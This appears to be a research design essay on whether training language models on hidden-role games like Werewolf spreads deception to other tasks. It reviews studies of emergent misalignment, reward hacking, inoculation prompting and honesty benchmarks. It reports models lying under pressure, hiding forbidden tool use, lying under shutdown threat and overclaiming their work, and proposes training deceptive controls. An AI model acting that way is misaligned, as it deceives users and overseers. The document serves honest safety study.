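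On a second benchmark, DeceptionBench, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. An item counts as deceptive if the reasoning agrees with the model's belief but the final answer contradicts it. The original Llama-3.1-8B had a deception rate of 26.94%. The rate was 34.46% after training on severely incorrect medical advice and 22.16% after training on standard medical advice, a gap of about 22 answers on the benchmark's 180 items. Training on subtly insecure code gave a rate of 31.61%, and training on severely insecure code gave 26.79%, almost the same as the original. Hu and colleagues report one score for each trained model, without repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how much of these smaller differences is due to chance.

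The study provides reasonable evidence that narrow training on false answers can lower honesty on unrelated tasks. Honesty on provided facts fell sharply in both of the smaller models after training on bad maths and medical data. But the size and even the direction of the change depend heavily on the test category, so a game study that reported only one category could mislead readers about whether deception spreads.

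### Small doses and larger models

Developers rarely fine-tune a model on one kind of data, so game transcripts would more likely be a small part of a larger mixture. Hu and colleagues tested how much bad data it takes to have an effect by adding different amounts of incorrect medical advice to 10,000 ordinary instruction-following examples. They report that 1% was enough to cut the honesty of Qwen2.5-7B on provided facts by 25% compared with the original model.

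Whether Llama-3.1-8B became less honest depends on the comparison. With 1% bad data, it scored 50.4 for honesty, above the original model's 47.8 but below the 62.8 of a model trained on the ordinary examples alone. The second comparison is the right one for testing spread because it isolates the effect of the bad data. Scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding stayed about the same with 5% to 20% bad data, so a general loss of ability probably doesn't explain the falls in honesty.

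The deception rates are less convincing on this point because they don't rise steadily with the share of bad data. Llama's rate was 25.7% with no bad data, 21.1% with 5%, 30.6% with 30% and 26.7% with 50%.

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments on four larger open models, the biggest being Qwen3-235B. All four showed higher rates of dishonesty and deception after training on flawed data, and subtle errors in the data were sometimes at least as harmful as severe ones. Both studies come from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and share several authors, so the new results extend the earlier work to bigger models but are not an independent check on it.

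Liu and colleagues report that when only 1% of the training data was bad medical data, dishonesty on provided facts rose by about 30 points for Qwen3-235B and 24 points for Seed-OSS-36B. These changes are measured from the original models, so some of the rise could come from the ordinary instruction data that made up the other 99%. In the earlier study, the same kind of data made Llama more honest on provided facts but much less honest on statistics (from 70.8 to 29.2), so the comparison could overstate or understate the effect of the bad data. Dishonesty fell as the share of bad data dropped from 50% to 1%, which is better evidence that the bad data contributed.

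### Reward from the listener

Most of this training is imitation, so the model gets no feedback on whether its bad answers fooled anyone. Hu and colleagues ran one experiment in which simulated users rated an AI therapist, which is closer to the rewards in a game.

Hu and colleagues used language models to write 50 therapy scenarios and about 20,000 opening messages, such as one from an office worker with a history of alcoholism who has a strong urge to start drinking again. Llama-3.1-8B played the therapist and GPT-4o-mini played the user. Some users were benign, while others were "biased" and might be pleased by a reply that encouraged the drinking. The users rated each reply, and the researchers trained the therapist to imitate the 10,000 best-rated conversations. In a second version, they used KTO, the method used to train one of the Werewolf models, with the 10,000 worst-rated conversations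 as examples to avoid.

After imitation training, the deception rate on DeceptionBench was 27.9% when no users were biased, 30.5% when a tenth were, and 36.5% when all were. After KTO, it was 32.2% when all users were biased. Hu and colleagues conclude that having 10% biased users is enough to make a model more deceptive, but on a 180-item test that increase is about five answers. The larger increase from no biased users to all biased users is more persuasive. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison on larger models and also found more dishonesty after training on biased users' preferences, again with a bigger effect from imitation than from KTO.

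This setup differs from a game like Werewolf. The therapist learns to please the person it is talking to, which it can do without deceiving them, while a werewolf has to leave the listener with a false belief. But the experiment does suggest that a model can become less honest on unrelated tests because of what its listeners rewarded, even when nobody wrote bad answers for it to copy.

Models can also earn reward by cheating on a task instead of doing what the developer wanted, which is usually called reward hacking. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on an existing set of low-stakes examples of this cheating, and the models became broadly misaligned. Similar examples without the cheating, used as a control, did not have this effect. These models, too, learned by imitating examples. Anthropic similarly describes a model that became more malicious after learning to cheat, except when the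 prompt had asked it to cheat.

### Asking for the bad behaviour

Inoculation prompts rely on that exception. Developers add an instruction to the training examples that openly requests the unwanted behaviour, and leave it out when they use the model. Tan and colleagues use a toy example to explain why this might help. A model learns from maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters, and normally picks up both habits. If each training example comes with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, and the model mostly learns to use capitals. In a version with Qwen2.5-7B, 75% of the replies were in capitalised English when the test prompt asked the model to be concise, compared with 2% for a model trained without the Spanish instruction. With a plainer test prompt the share was only 35%, so even in this toy example the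 result depended on the test prompt.

The penalty in imitation training is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the recorded reply. Suppose the original model gives a certain kind of reply 1% of the time to the plain prompt and 50% of the time when the prompt requests it. The penalty is then about 4.6 with the plain prompt and 0.7 with the request. A reply that is already likely requires less change to the model's weights, so there is less change to spread to other situations.

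Tan and colleagues added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to their insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular-taste data. The instruction greatly reduced broad misalignment in all three cases, while the models kept the narrow habits. A more specific instruction, which said that the model's code often had subtle errors, also worked on the insecure code. A nearly identical instruction that didn't mention errors failed, so the protection came from what the instruction described and not just from the extra text. Surprisingly, "You are evil" was far less effective than "You are malicious".

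In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on four kinds of unwanted behaviour. In one experiment they trained Qwen-2-7B on programs that passed the single test shown in the prompt but failed two hidden ones. When the training prompt asked for a program that worked only on the visible test, the trained model cheated less and solved more problems properly. Two of the four instructions they tried produced a model that solved more problems than the original model, even though every training example was a cheat. In another experiment, on excessive agreement with users, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective.

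They also found a rough way to choose an instruction before training. The more strongly an instruction brought out the bad behaviour in the original model, the better it tended to work during training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in the four cases they could measure. However, *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that in its experiments on emergent misalignment, the instructions often failed to bring out the bad behaviour at all, perhaps because the original models refused harmful requests. After trying ten rephrasings, the researchers had more success when they asked the model to play a villainous advisor.

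Inoculation can also leave bad behaviour that a different prompt can trigger. Tan and colleagues elicited misaligned answers with a short test prompt about the security of the model's code, even though that prompt didn't appear in training and contained no request for general malice. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) cites later work that found the same problem with harmless prompts that resemble the inoculation prompt. It also cites Riché and Warncke (2026), who found that a fixed training prompt can make good behaviour, as well as bad, depend on that prompt. The paper proposes training on a small set of clean examples without the inoculation prompt, so that training also covers how to behave when nobody requests anything bad.

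### How much of this applies to games

A werewolf's role prompt closely resembles an inoculation prompt. It gives the model the role of a werewolf who wins by staying hidden, so lying is the expected behavior. It may even be a better inoculation prompt than the ones in these experiments, because models that refuse to act as a malicious assistant will usually play a werewolf, and in the Among Us study even the untrained impostors accused other players. If the explanation of inoculation is right, training a model on a lie it would already tell should change its character relatively little.

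But the evidence for this protection comes mostly from training by imitation. Neither of the two inoculation papers from 2025 tested reinforcement learning, though Tan and colleagues mention work by Azarbal and colleagues in which a related method reduced reward hacking during reinforcement learning. Wichers and colleagues saw signs in early experiments that inoculation wears off with more training, and reinforcement learning can continue for a very large number of games. The role prompt also accounts only for the fact that the model will lie, not for the particular ways of winning trust that the model discovers over thousands of attempts and that the reward strengthens.

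The legitimate-purpose experiment also differs from a game because nobody is deceived. Someone who asks for insecure code to show to a class gets what they wanted. In Werewolf, the model does deceive the other players. They agree to this by accepting the rules, but the model's reward comes from their mistakes. The game therefore falls somewhere between the educational code, where nobody is misled, and the original insecure code, where the user is misled without having agreed to it. The results for those two cases don't offer an obvious way to predict the effect of training on the game.

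The permission to deceive also covers fewer lies than it seems to. The crewmates in the Among Us study, who are on the honest side, invented evidence too, although their prompts contain no request to deceive anybody. If permission is what keeps deception from spreading, the crewmates' invented evidence should be more likely than the impostors' lies to affect the model's honesty elsewhere. Nobody appears to have tested this, so it would be a mistake to check the honesty of only the models with the most practice in sanctioned lying.

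## Training groups and matched controls

If a model lies to users more often after training as a werewolf, the cause could be the reward for deceiving people. It could also be the thousands of suspicious conversations the model took part in, its practice at arguing for votes, or the reward for beating somebody. The secure-code control in the emergent misalignment experiments had to rule out only a few alternatives. Game training has more components that might change a model, so a study of it needs more control groups. Every group should start as a copy of the same model, and each control group should leave out something that training in a deceptive role includes.

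### The untouched model and the deceptive role

The untouched model gets no game training but takes all the tests. This control is needed because models differ widely in how much they deceive even before game training. Casey and colleagues saw deception rates from 6% to 100% in their game, though they hadn't trained any of the models on it. They speculate that earlier reinforcement learning may have encouraged deception wherever it raised the reward.

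The main group plays only a deceptive role. The Minion in One Night Werewolf is a good choice, because Zhang and colleagues found that several models could learn to steer votes in that role. Frozen models should play everybody else, so that the trained model practises only deception. Self-play, in which the model plays against copies of itself, would save computing time. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used it for two-player games, with one set of weights playing both sides and the prompt indicating which side the model was on. In a hidden-role game, however, self-play would mix practice at deceiving with practice at catching deceivers, as it did for Jiang and colleagues' Werewolf model.

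### A truthful role in the same game

The truthful-role group plays the same game but wins by getting the others to see the truth. It reads the same rules and kinds of accusations, and it also has to win votes. If its lie rate rises as much as the Minion group's, the cause is probably something the two roles share, such as constant suspicion or practice at persuasion.

This control is imperfect because players in truthful roles sometimes conceal information or lie. Avalon's Merlin has to hide what he knows, and an ordinary villager may falsely claim to be the seer to draw the werewolves' attack away from the real one. In the Among Us study, crewmates made up evidence. A reward that penalizes revealing hidden information, like the one Zhang and colleagues used, could also teach a player on the good side to conceal things. If the truthful-role model also learns to mislead, the difference between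 the groups will probably understate how much deception spreads.

The fixed-role Avalon runs by Zhang and colleagues come close to the comparison we need, because one model played only as a Servant and another only as a Minion. Testing these two models for honesty would be informative, but neither clearly improved at the game, so they may not have learned much that could spread. Another problem is that the Minion knows who is evil while the Servant has to work it out, so a difference in honesty could come from having a secret rather than from lying about it.

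One solution is to add an informed villager to One Night Werewolf. Like the Minion, this player knows who the Werewolf is and picks a target for the others to vote against. Both roles earn the share of the other players' votes that go to their target, so if two of three vote for it, the reward is 2/3 in either group. The Minion's target must be innocent, while the informed villager's must be the Werewolf. The two roles therefore have the same knowledge and nearly the same task, but only the Minion needs the other players to reach a wrong conclusion.

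The informed villager could still invent evidence against the real Werewolf. The game program can count many such lies because it records each player's role and what they did at night. Penalising these lies in the main control would be a mistake, because it would make the control a form of honesty training. The gap between the groups would then include any honesty the control had gained.

### Open roles and Tic-Tac-Toe

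Another group plays with all the roles revealed, which removes the secrecy but keeps the discussion and the vote. This takes some redesign, because a village that can see the Werewolf's card will simply vote for the Werewolf. The model then learns nothing. The algorithm that Zhang and colleagues used, called GRPO, plays a group of games and scores each one by how far its reward *R* is from the group's average:

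*A* = (*R* − *μ*) / (*σ* + *ε*),

where *μ* is the average, *σ* is the standard deviation and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the village wins every game in the group, *R* equals *μ* each time and every score is zero.

In a better version, every player is a villager and is told that the others are too, and the players vote on who keeps watch that night. The model earns reward when the others vote for its candidate, and the program gives everyone the same facts about the candidates. The model still practises persuasion, but it has no secret to protect. If this group becomes as dishonest as the Minion group, learning to win votes may be enough to cause the change.

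The remaining game group plays Tic-Tac-Toe, a competitive game with no conversation or hidden information. It is useful because training on games can change how well a model reasons, and better reasoning alone might raise or lower a model's score on an honesty test. Liu and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, each on a single game, then gave each copy eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning. Each copy also played a new game, Truth and Deception, against Gemini-2.0-Flash, in which one player knows which statement is true and tries to mislead the other through conversation.

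| Game training | Average on reasoning tests | Wins at Truth and Deception |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 49.6% |
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 41.3 | 79.9% |
| Kuhn Poker | 43.4 | 81.6% |
| Simple Negotiation | 40.0 | 82.8% |
| All three | 44.5 | 84.0% |

(The text of the paper's appendix gives slightly different averages for the single-game runs, but they are still well above 34.)

Tic-Tac-Toe training raised the win rate at a deception game by 30 percentage points, although the model never had to say anything misleading in training. Much of the rise probably came from learning to follow the rules and produce usable answers, since the instruct version of the model, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions, won 75.5% of these games with no game training. If the researchers had trained only on Werewolf and seen the same rise, they might well have credited it to practice at lying.

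An instruct model is a better starting point. Training on all three games raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's reasoning average only from 74.1 to 75.9, so better reasoning is less likely to explain a change in honesty. The honesty tests also make more sense for a model that already acts as an assistant.

The choice of opponent also matters. The base model averaged 43.4 on the reasoning tests after training on Kuhn Poker against itself, 33.4 after training against a frozen Gemini model, and 29.6 after training against a frozen Mistral model, which is below its score before training. If the Minion faces frozen opponents, the Tic-Tac-Toe player should too, because otherwise a difference between them might come from the type of opponent rather than from lying.

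### Separating the role from the reward

It would also help to have a model that plays the same deceptive role but gets no extra reward for deceiving well. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, used a similar idea, though they didn't study social deduction games. In one task, a model judges whether a Python function is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the function fails, and a program checks that input. The model gets a reward of *r* if the input works, but it gets *b* for any answer of "correct", unchecked. When the function is buggy, answering "correct" is therefore a bluff that always gets *b*, while an honest attempt gets *r* only with probability *p*.

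If *k* of the *n* answers in a group are bluffs, the average bluff scores

((*n* − *k*) / *n*) × (*b* − *pr*)

relative to the group's average. Suppose that three of eight answers are bluffs, with *b* = 0.7, *r* = 1 and *p* = 0.6. The bluffs score 5/8 × 0.1, or about +0.06, and the honest attempts score about −0.04, so training favours bluffing. This simple comparison predicts that honesty should survive when *pr*/*b* is above 1. None of the runs above that threshold ended in collapse, which Bottman and Oblomkov define as giving the honest answer at most 20% of the time.

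They then compared two reward schemes, mainly on a logic puzzle with the same structure. The "checker" rewards an honest answer only if the supporting work is valid. The "lottery" rewards an honest answer at random, with a probability equal to the starting model's success rate. Both give the same average reward at the start, but only the checker's average rises as the model improves. In nine matched pairs below the threshold, five of the checker runs ended at least 60% honest, two ended between that level and collapse, and two collapsed. All nine lottery runs collapsed. The initial reward therefore can't explain the difference. Some checker runs avoided collapse because the model got better at the honest task before bluffing took over.

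A similar control for the game would train a model to play the Minion with the same prompts and opponents but with copied rewards. Each game would get the reward that a game in the real Minion run earned at the same point in training. The two runs would then have the same reward rate throughout, but in the copied-reward run the reward wouldn't depend on whether the deception worked. If both models became equally dishonest outside the game, rewarding successful deception would be an unlikely cause. However, random rewards aren't completely neutral. Liu and colleagues note that they might strengthen a model's existing tendencies, and a Minion already tends to lie.

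Training a model only on a deceptive role could also do harm by leaving out practice at being straightforward. When Bottman and Oblomkov trained a coding model only on buggy programs, the share of correct programs it called correct fell from 80% to zero within 30 updates. This was a single run, but a model that is never rewarded for telling the truth could fail in the same way. The Tic-Tac-Toe group helps check for this, because its training doesn't reward truthful conversation either.

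### A model that learns to lie to users

If the tests find no drop in honesty in any of the game groups, they might be unable to detect the kind of dishonesty that training produces. A group trained to lie to users serves as a positive control, because the tests should detect its dishonesty.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) suggests one way to train the deceptive model. The study used reinforcement learning to train agents to succeed at tasks such as online shopping, where human raters rarely inspect everything an agent has done. Deception rose to nearly 100% on all the tasks, and in a search task some agents hid their use of forbidden tools. This approach suits a game study because the model learns through reward and deceives the person judging its work. The paper's own training method kept deception near 0% on the same tasks, so it could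 also supply an honest model for comparison.

However, a test could catch a model that deceives almost every time and still miss a Minion whose lie rate has risen by five percentage points. So it would be sensible to save copies of the positive control early in training, when it lies only a little more than the untouched model.

The code-review task is a possible alternative, because researchers can make bluffing more or less attractive by changing the payments. On the logic puzzle, Bottman and Oblomkov also checked whether the collapsed models still encoded the answer. They fitted a simple classifier to the models' internal activations before reinforcement learning, and it could still largely separate the two kinds of puzzle afterwards. This suggests that the models had become dishonest and not just worse at logic.

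### What should match

**Starting model.** All groups should start with identical weights, because earlier training can change how a model responds to the same reward. On a harder version of the logic puzzle, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a model with a small reward for honesty from the start, and it ended 20% to 47% honest. When they first trained it with a reward only for valid work, and then with the same small reward for honesty, it ended 78% to 82% honest.

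The groups should make the same number of updates, and the researchers should choose the number of games per update so that the model in each group trains on about the same number of its own tokens. Matching the number of games isn't enough, because the number of tokens per game can change during training. In the runs by Liu and colleagues, games lengthened from an average of 1.7 moves to 9.6 while the reasoning per move fell from about 4,100 tokens to 2,000, so the total per game rose from roughly 7,000 tokens to 19,000.

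**Reward rate.** With GRPO, a model learns nothing from a group of games that all end the same way. If it wins half its games, fewer than 1% of groups of eight will be all wins or all losses, but if it wins 90%, about 43% will be. Using stronger or weaker frozen opponents can bring the models' win rates closer together. Simply increasing the reward for honest play is risky. When Bottman and Oblomkov set *pr*/*b* to 3, their two code models ended up calling about half of the correct programs buggy.

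**Distance from the starting model.** A common measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of

log *p*(trained) − log *p*(start)

over replies written by the trained model, where the two terms are the probabilities that the trained and starting models give to the same reply. A larger number means that the trained model writes things the starting model would have found less likely. Zhang and colleagues penalise this distance during training, while Liu and colleagues set the penalty to zero, so a Minion from one recipe and a Tic-Tac-Toe player from the other would make a poor comparison. The researchers should measure distance on neutral prompts, such as requests to summarise an article. If they matched the groups on the honesty questions themselves, they could remove the very change they were looking for.

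**Response length.** Zhang's Assassin learned to say very little, while one of the Minions learned to write much longer messages. Very short responses can also be a sign that training has damaged the model. When Liu and colleagues removed the part of their method that scores each role against its own average reward, the model almost stopped writing out its reasoning and its maths score fell from 35% to 12%. Such a model might fail an honesty test because it no longer reasons through the questions.

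**Gain in skill.** Testing a Minion that hasn't learned to mislead anyone reveals little about whether learned deception spreads. The Minion and the informed villager can be compared directly on how many more votes they win for their targets after training. The researchers should measure this on a fixed set of game positions, since a trained model might otherwise look better just because it reaches easier ones. Bottman and Oblomkov made a similar correction. In their runs just below the threshold, the trained models' honest attempts were valid 12 points more often than the starting model's, and about 11 of those points came from real improvement.

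### When the groups do not match

The groups can't be matched on every factor at once. A Minion may need more training than an informed villager to reach the same skill level, and by then it may have moved further from the starting model. The researchers can fix the starting model, the number of updates and the type of opponent in advance. For the other factors, they should save a copy of each model at regular intervals and compare the groups in more than one way.

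In an invented example, the Minion and the informed villager each train for 400 updates. The Minion ends with a lie rate of 32% and a distance of 0.08, and the villager ends with 26% and 0.05, a gap of 6 points in lie rate. But the Minion's lie rate was 27% after 240 updates, when its distance was also 0.05, so the gap at equal distance is only 1 point. Most of the 6-point gap may therefore come from how much the Minion changed in general, or from its extra training. A gap of about 6 points at equal updates, distance and skill would be much stronger evidence that deception had spread.

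The researchers should choose which copies to compare before they look at the honesty scores, because with enough saved copies they could find a pair to support almost any conclusion. If the comparisons disagree, they should report all of them and say that the cause is unresolved.

### The same lies in different settings

Everyone playing Werewolf has agreed to the lying, and results from inoculation prompting suggest that this kind of permission could limit how far deception spreads beyond the game. Testing this requires keeping the lies the same while changing the setting. That is hard with reinforcement learning, because a model will learn different lies in different settings. It is easier to record the Minion's successful lies and train fresh copies of the starting model to imitate them.

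In one version of the training data, the prompt states the rules and says that this is a game. Another version puts the same words in a workplace inquiry, in which a committee must decide who leaked a document. A lie like "I was with Carla all evening" fits both settings, but "I am the seer" fits only the game, so the researchers should keep only the lies that fit both. The last version describes the game and adds that every player has agreed to be lied to. If consent keeps deception from spreading, the model trained on the workplace version should become the least honest.

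Each version also needs a group trained to imitate truthful replies to the same prompts. Otherwise we couldn't tell whether the lies or the setting had changed the model. *Rift* (2026) only prompted its models, but researchers could use its pairs of lies and truths as training data. In one prompt, the model plays a bluffing game where it knows the answer to a question and has to make the user believe something false, choosing its own lie. The paired prompt asks the model to help a teammate with the same fact. Of 35 facts, Qwen-7B knew the answer and chose to lie on 24, and Phi-3 did so on 11. Researchers would therefore have to test the starting model to find the usable facts, then use the same facts for both groups.

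Small changes in a prompt can affect whether a model lies, even without training. In *Lying to Win* (2026), models played one game under three sets of incentives. No model lied when the prompt contained no threat or only the prospect of losing, but some lied when it included a threat of shutdown. The stakes should therefore be about equal in every version. For example, a werewolf who risks losing a round is a poor match for an employee who risks losing a job, because the employee has much more to lose.

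*The Point of No Return* (2026) offers more varied material, with 2,500 honest and 2,500 deceptive examples from each model it studied. The examples come from a bluffing game and from settings such as investment advice, car sales and a job negotiation, and the models deceived without being told to. These examples would be useful for checking whether a result holds for other kinds of lies, but they can't replace the three versions of the same lie, because a car salesman who hides a fault and a card player who bluffs differ in much more than whether they are playing a game.

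The versions may still differ in how much they change the model. A lie that is likely in a game may be unlikely in a workplace inquiry, so the model has to change more to learn it there. This difference may be part of how permission protects a model, so the researchers should report how much each version changes the model and not try too hard to equalise the amounts.

### How much training

The amount of training is the other factor to vary, and saved copies of the model make this easy. Testing only the final model could be misleading, because training might have stopped during a serious drop in honesty that a longer run would have reversed, or before a drop began. In the logic puzzle, some of the runs that Bottman and Oblomkov trained just above the threshold fell from 99% honest to between 84% and 94% before recovering to at least 94%. On code, the early drop was much deeper. Tests after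 0, 100, 200 and 400 updates would show the trend reasonably well. If dishonesty rises with the Minion's training but not with the informed villager's, that is harder to attribute to other causes than a single difference at the end.

### A complete design

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would be a practical starting model. Liu and colleagues trained it for 400 updates, with 128 samples per update, in about 16 hours on eight H100 processors. Qwen3-8B took about 28 hours. At those speeds, running each of the six reinforcement learning groups below once would take four to seven days on an eight-processor machine. The actual time would probably be longer, because the frozen players in a discussion game also have to write messages, and repeating the runs would add more. The imitation groups should take much less time, since they train on recorded text. Zhang and colleagues report no vote-steering result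 for the Llama model, so a short pilot should first check that it can learn to play the Minion.

| Group | Training | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | None | The model was already this dishonest |
| Minion | Reward for votes against an innocent player | None: this is the group of main interest |
| Informed villager | Reward for votes against the Werewolf | Suspicion, secret knowledge or the game's content changed the model |
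| Open roles | Reward for votes for a candidate, with no secrets | Learning to win votes was enough |
| Tic-Tac-Toe | Reward for beating a frozen opponent | Competition or a change in reasoning was enough |
| Minion with copied rewards | The Minion's role, with reward unrelated to its own success | Playing the role was enough, even if deception didn't pay |
| Positive control | Reward for misleading a user about its work | The tests can't detect dishonesty |
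| Lies, game stated | Imitation of recorded lies | Copying lies was enough, without reward for success |
| Lies, game removed | The same lies in a workplace inquiry | The game setting limited the spread |
| Lies, permission given | The same lies, with the players' consent stated | Explicit consent limited the spread |
| Truthful replies, three groups | Imitation of truthful replies to the same three sets of prompts | The setting, not the lying, changed the model |

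A team that can't run all of these groups should keep the untouched model, the Minion, the informed villager and the positive control. It could add the Tic-Tac-Toe group next, since that needs no new game and would reveal the side effects of reinforcement learning that are least related to deception.

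## Honesty tests outside the game, before and after training

All the training groups start from the same weights, so researchers need only one set of "before" scores. The tests have to distinguish lying from other changes, because hundreds of updates on Werewolf could also make a model more forgetful, more evasive or more inclined to role-play. The best existing tool for separating lies from mistakes is MASK, the benchmark that Hu and colleagues ran on models trained on bad code, maths and medical advice.

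### How MASK tells a lie from a mistake

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, collected 1,500 test items and made 1,000 of them public. Most concern a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. (It was 11.4%.)

To find out what a model believes, the researchers ask about the proposition three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions. If the answers disagree, or the model doesn't know, they record "no belief". They also give the model a pressure prompt, which gives it a reason to say something false without explicitly telling it to lie. A second language model then converts each reply into a value for the proposition: above 5%, not above 5%, or no clear answer. A program compares the values and counts a contradiction as a lie.

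Suppose the pressure prompt makes the model a press aide to a senator who has campaigned on the claim that fewer than one American in twenty was poor in 2020. A reporter asks the aide whether that is true. Before game training, the model believes the rate was above 5% and tells the reporter so. After training, it tells the reporter that the rate was below 5%. There are at least three ways this could have happened:

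| Model | Neutral answers | Answer to the reporter | Accuracy test | MASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Above 5% | Above 5% | Right | Honest |
| After: learned to lie | Above 5% | Below 5% | Wrong | Lie |
| After: lost the fact | Below 5% | Below 5% | Wrong | Honest, but inaccurate |
| After: became unsure | Inconsistent | Below 5% | Wrong | No belief, so not a lie |

A test that only compared the reporter's answer with the truth would treat the last three rows as the same failure.

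MASK's headline score has a different weakness, because a model can score well through ignorance. The score is 1 minus the share of all items on which the model lies, so an item on which the model has no belief counts the same as an honest answer, and a model that knows very little has few chances to lie. The lowest lie rate that Ren and colleagues report, 13.1%, is for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which held accurate beliefs on only 23% of the items.

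Game training could produce the same illusion. A model might have beliefs on 80 of 100 items before training and lie on 32 of them, then have beliefs on 60 and lie on 27 afterwards. Its lie rate across all items would fall from 32% to 27%, but its lie rate on items where it has a belief would rise from 40% to 45%. Ren and colleagues report a version of their results that leaves out the items without a belief, and a study of game training should do the same. It should also repeat the comparison on only the items where the starting model and all the trained models hold the same belief, so that the models are compared on the same items.

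The results should report evasion separately from honest answers and lies. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a practical starting model for the experiment, was explicitly honest on 18.8% of the items and lied on 23.5%. On the rest, it evaded the question or had no stable belief. If game training turned many evasions into lies, or many honest answers into evasions, a single honesty score would hide part of the change.

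The measurements are also fairly noisy. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, the final result matched the automated one in 86.4% of cases. A game-trained model may write in a different style from its control, so it would help to check the judge by hand on each group's answers. When the pressure prompt was repeated ten times for each item, the Llama model lied at least once on 46.7% of items, about double the rate for one attempt. Averaging over several attempts would give a steadier estimate.

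### From another game to an agent's own work

MASK covers only one kind of situation, an assistant under pressure. To find out how far deception has spread, researchers need tests that range from similar to the game to very different from it.

The test closest to the training game is another deception game that the model hasn't trained on. Four Bridges suits this purpose because it assigns nobody a deceptive role. A player alone in a food room earns 2 points, two players who share one earn 1 each, and three or more earn nothing. A player who enters the deadly room loses a point. The model that knows which room is deadly can therefore get the top score either by keeping quiet or by warning everyone and agreeing on who goes where. Casey and colleagues had three judge models label the messages without knowing which player had this information, and a program combined the labels with the facts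 of the game.

In a second version of the game, all the players know that one of them has been told which room is deadly, but the others don't know who. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. But the number of runs that Casey and colleagues classified as false statements rose from 1 to 42, and in 39 of those the informed model denied having the information. This version would be especially useful after Werewolf training, because much of playing a werewolf is denying secret knowledge.

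*BeHonest* (Chern, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a broad honesty benchmark, includes 162 Werewolf questions. Each gives the model the role of a werewolf, and the lying rate is the share of replies in which the model pretends not to be one. The training rewards this behaviour, so a rise in the lying rate wouldn't count as spread.

The lying rate also depends heavily on the model's competence. Llama-2-13B had the lowest rate, 6.8%, largely because it revealed its role with phrases like "as one of werewolves", while GPT-4o lied 96.9% of the time. Training that only taught a model not to reveal its role would therefore look like a large drop in honesty.

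The Werewolf items can also distort BeHonest's overall deception score, which averages them with three other tests. Llama-3-8B scored 64.2 overall, with a lying rate of 53.1% on the Werewolf items. If game training raised that rate to 100% and changed nothing else, the overall score would rise to 75.9. The items are better used to check whether the model has learned to hide its role.

Role-play is a step further away. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, had one model play a seller who wants a buyer to come to a house showing. The seller's prompt lists the true features of the house, so a false claim is unlikely to come from poor general knowledge. The score, called belief misalignment, measures how far the conversation moves the buyer's beliefs from the truth. Before rescaling, it is

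*R* = (*d*(after) − *d*(before)) / *n*,

where *d* is the total gap between the buyer's beliefs and the facts, and *n* is the number of messages from the seller. Suppose a house has neither a garage nor a garden, and the buyer starts out giving each a 50% chance, for a total gap of 1.0. After two messages the buyer is 90% sure of a garage and still unsure about the garden. The gap is now 1.4, and *R* is 0.4 / 2 = 0.2. An honest seller who brought the gap below 1.0 would get a negative value.

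This measure can detect a misleading statement that is literally true, which MASK would miss. It also correlated more strongly with human ratings of deception (0.79) than a count of false statements did (0.61). But a seller who says nothing about the missing garage doesn't change the buyer's beliefs and scores zero, so researchers should count omissions separately.

For negotiation, Abdulhai and colleagues used Deal or No Deal, in which two models bargain over a set of items, and scored it the same way. Most models were bad at the task and answered very literally, which kept their deception low. Training on any strategic game might make them better bargainers, and that alone could raise their deception scores, so the informed villager and Tic-Tac-Toe groups are essential for this test.

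MASK's prompts often assign a role too, but they involve ordinary work, such as press statements and grant proposals, with no opponent to beat.

Testing whether an assistant lies when it has no reason to is harder than it sounds. BeHonest includes plain factual questions and treats a model as knowing an answer if it gets the question right when sampled repeatedly. The score is the share of these known questions that the model answers correctly in its single most likely reply. However, a model that had begun to lie for no reason might also fail the repeated questions, and its lies would then be mistaken for ignorance. Casey and colleagues mention work by Wu and colleagues (2026) on deception under harmless prompts, which is closer to what the experiment needs. A simple addition would be to reuse the house descriptions and ask the model to summarise one for its owner, since the facts are in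 the prompt and nobody gains from a false summary.

The last test is whether an agent reports honestly on its own work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a case in which an agent changed the code but wrongly claimed that the change fixed the problem, and the user discovered this only by checking. To score this kind of honesty, researchers could use the file reviews in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), where agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. An incomplete run counts as misleading if the agent claims a full review or doesn't disclose the gap. This test needs no invented character or secret, and researchers can check the agent's report against the record of which files it opened.

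The number of misleading reports and the share of incomplete runs that are misleading both matter to a user, but the share is the better measure of honesty. Suppose game training makes an agent lazier, so that it leaves files unread in 80 of 100 runs instead of 60, while 70% of its incomplete runs are misleading both before and after. The number of misleading reports rises from 42 to 56, but the agent is no more likely than before to hide the gap when it leaves files unread.

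The next table gives examples of scores without any game training.

| Situation | Test | What it scores | Example without game training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen game | Four Bridges | Share of runs with deceptive behaviour | 86% (Qwen3.6-27B) |
| Role-play | House seller | Movement of the buyer's beliefs away from the truth, rescaled to 0–1 | 0.49 (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) |
| Negotiation | Deal or No Deal | The same, for the other bargainer | 0.16 (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) |
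| Assistant under pressure | MASK | Share of items with a lie | 23.5% (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) |
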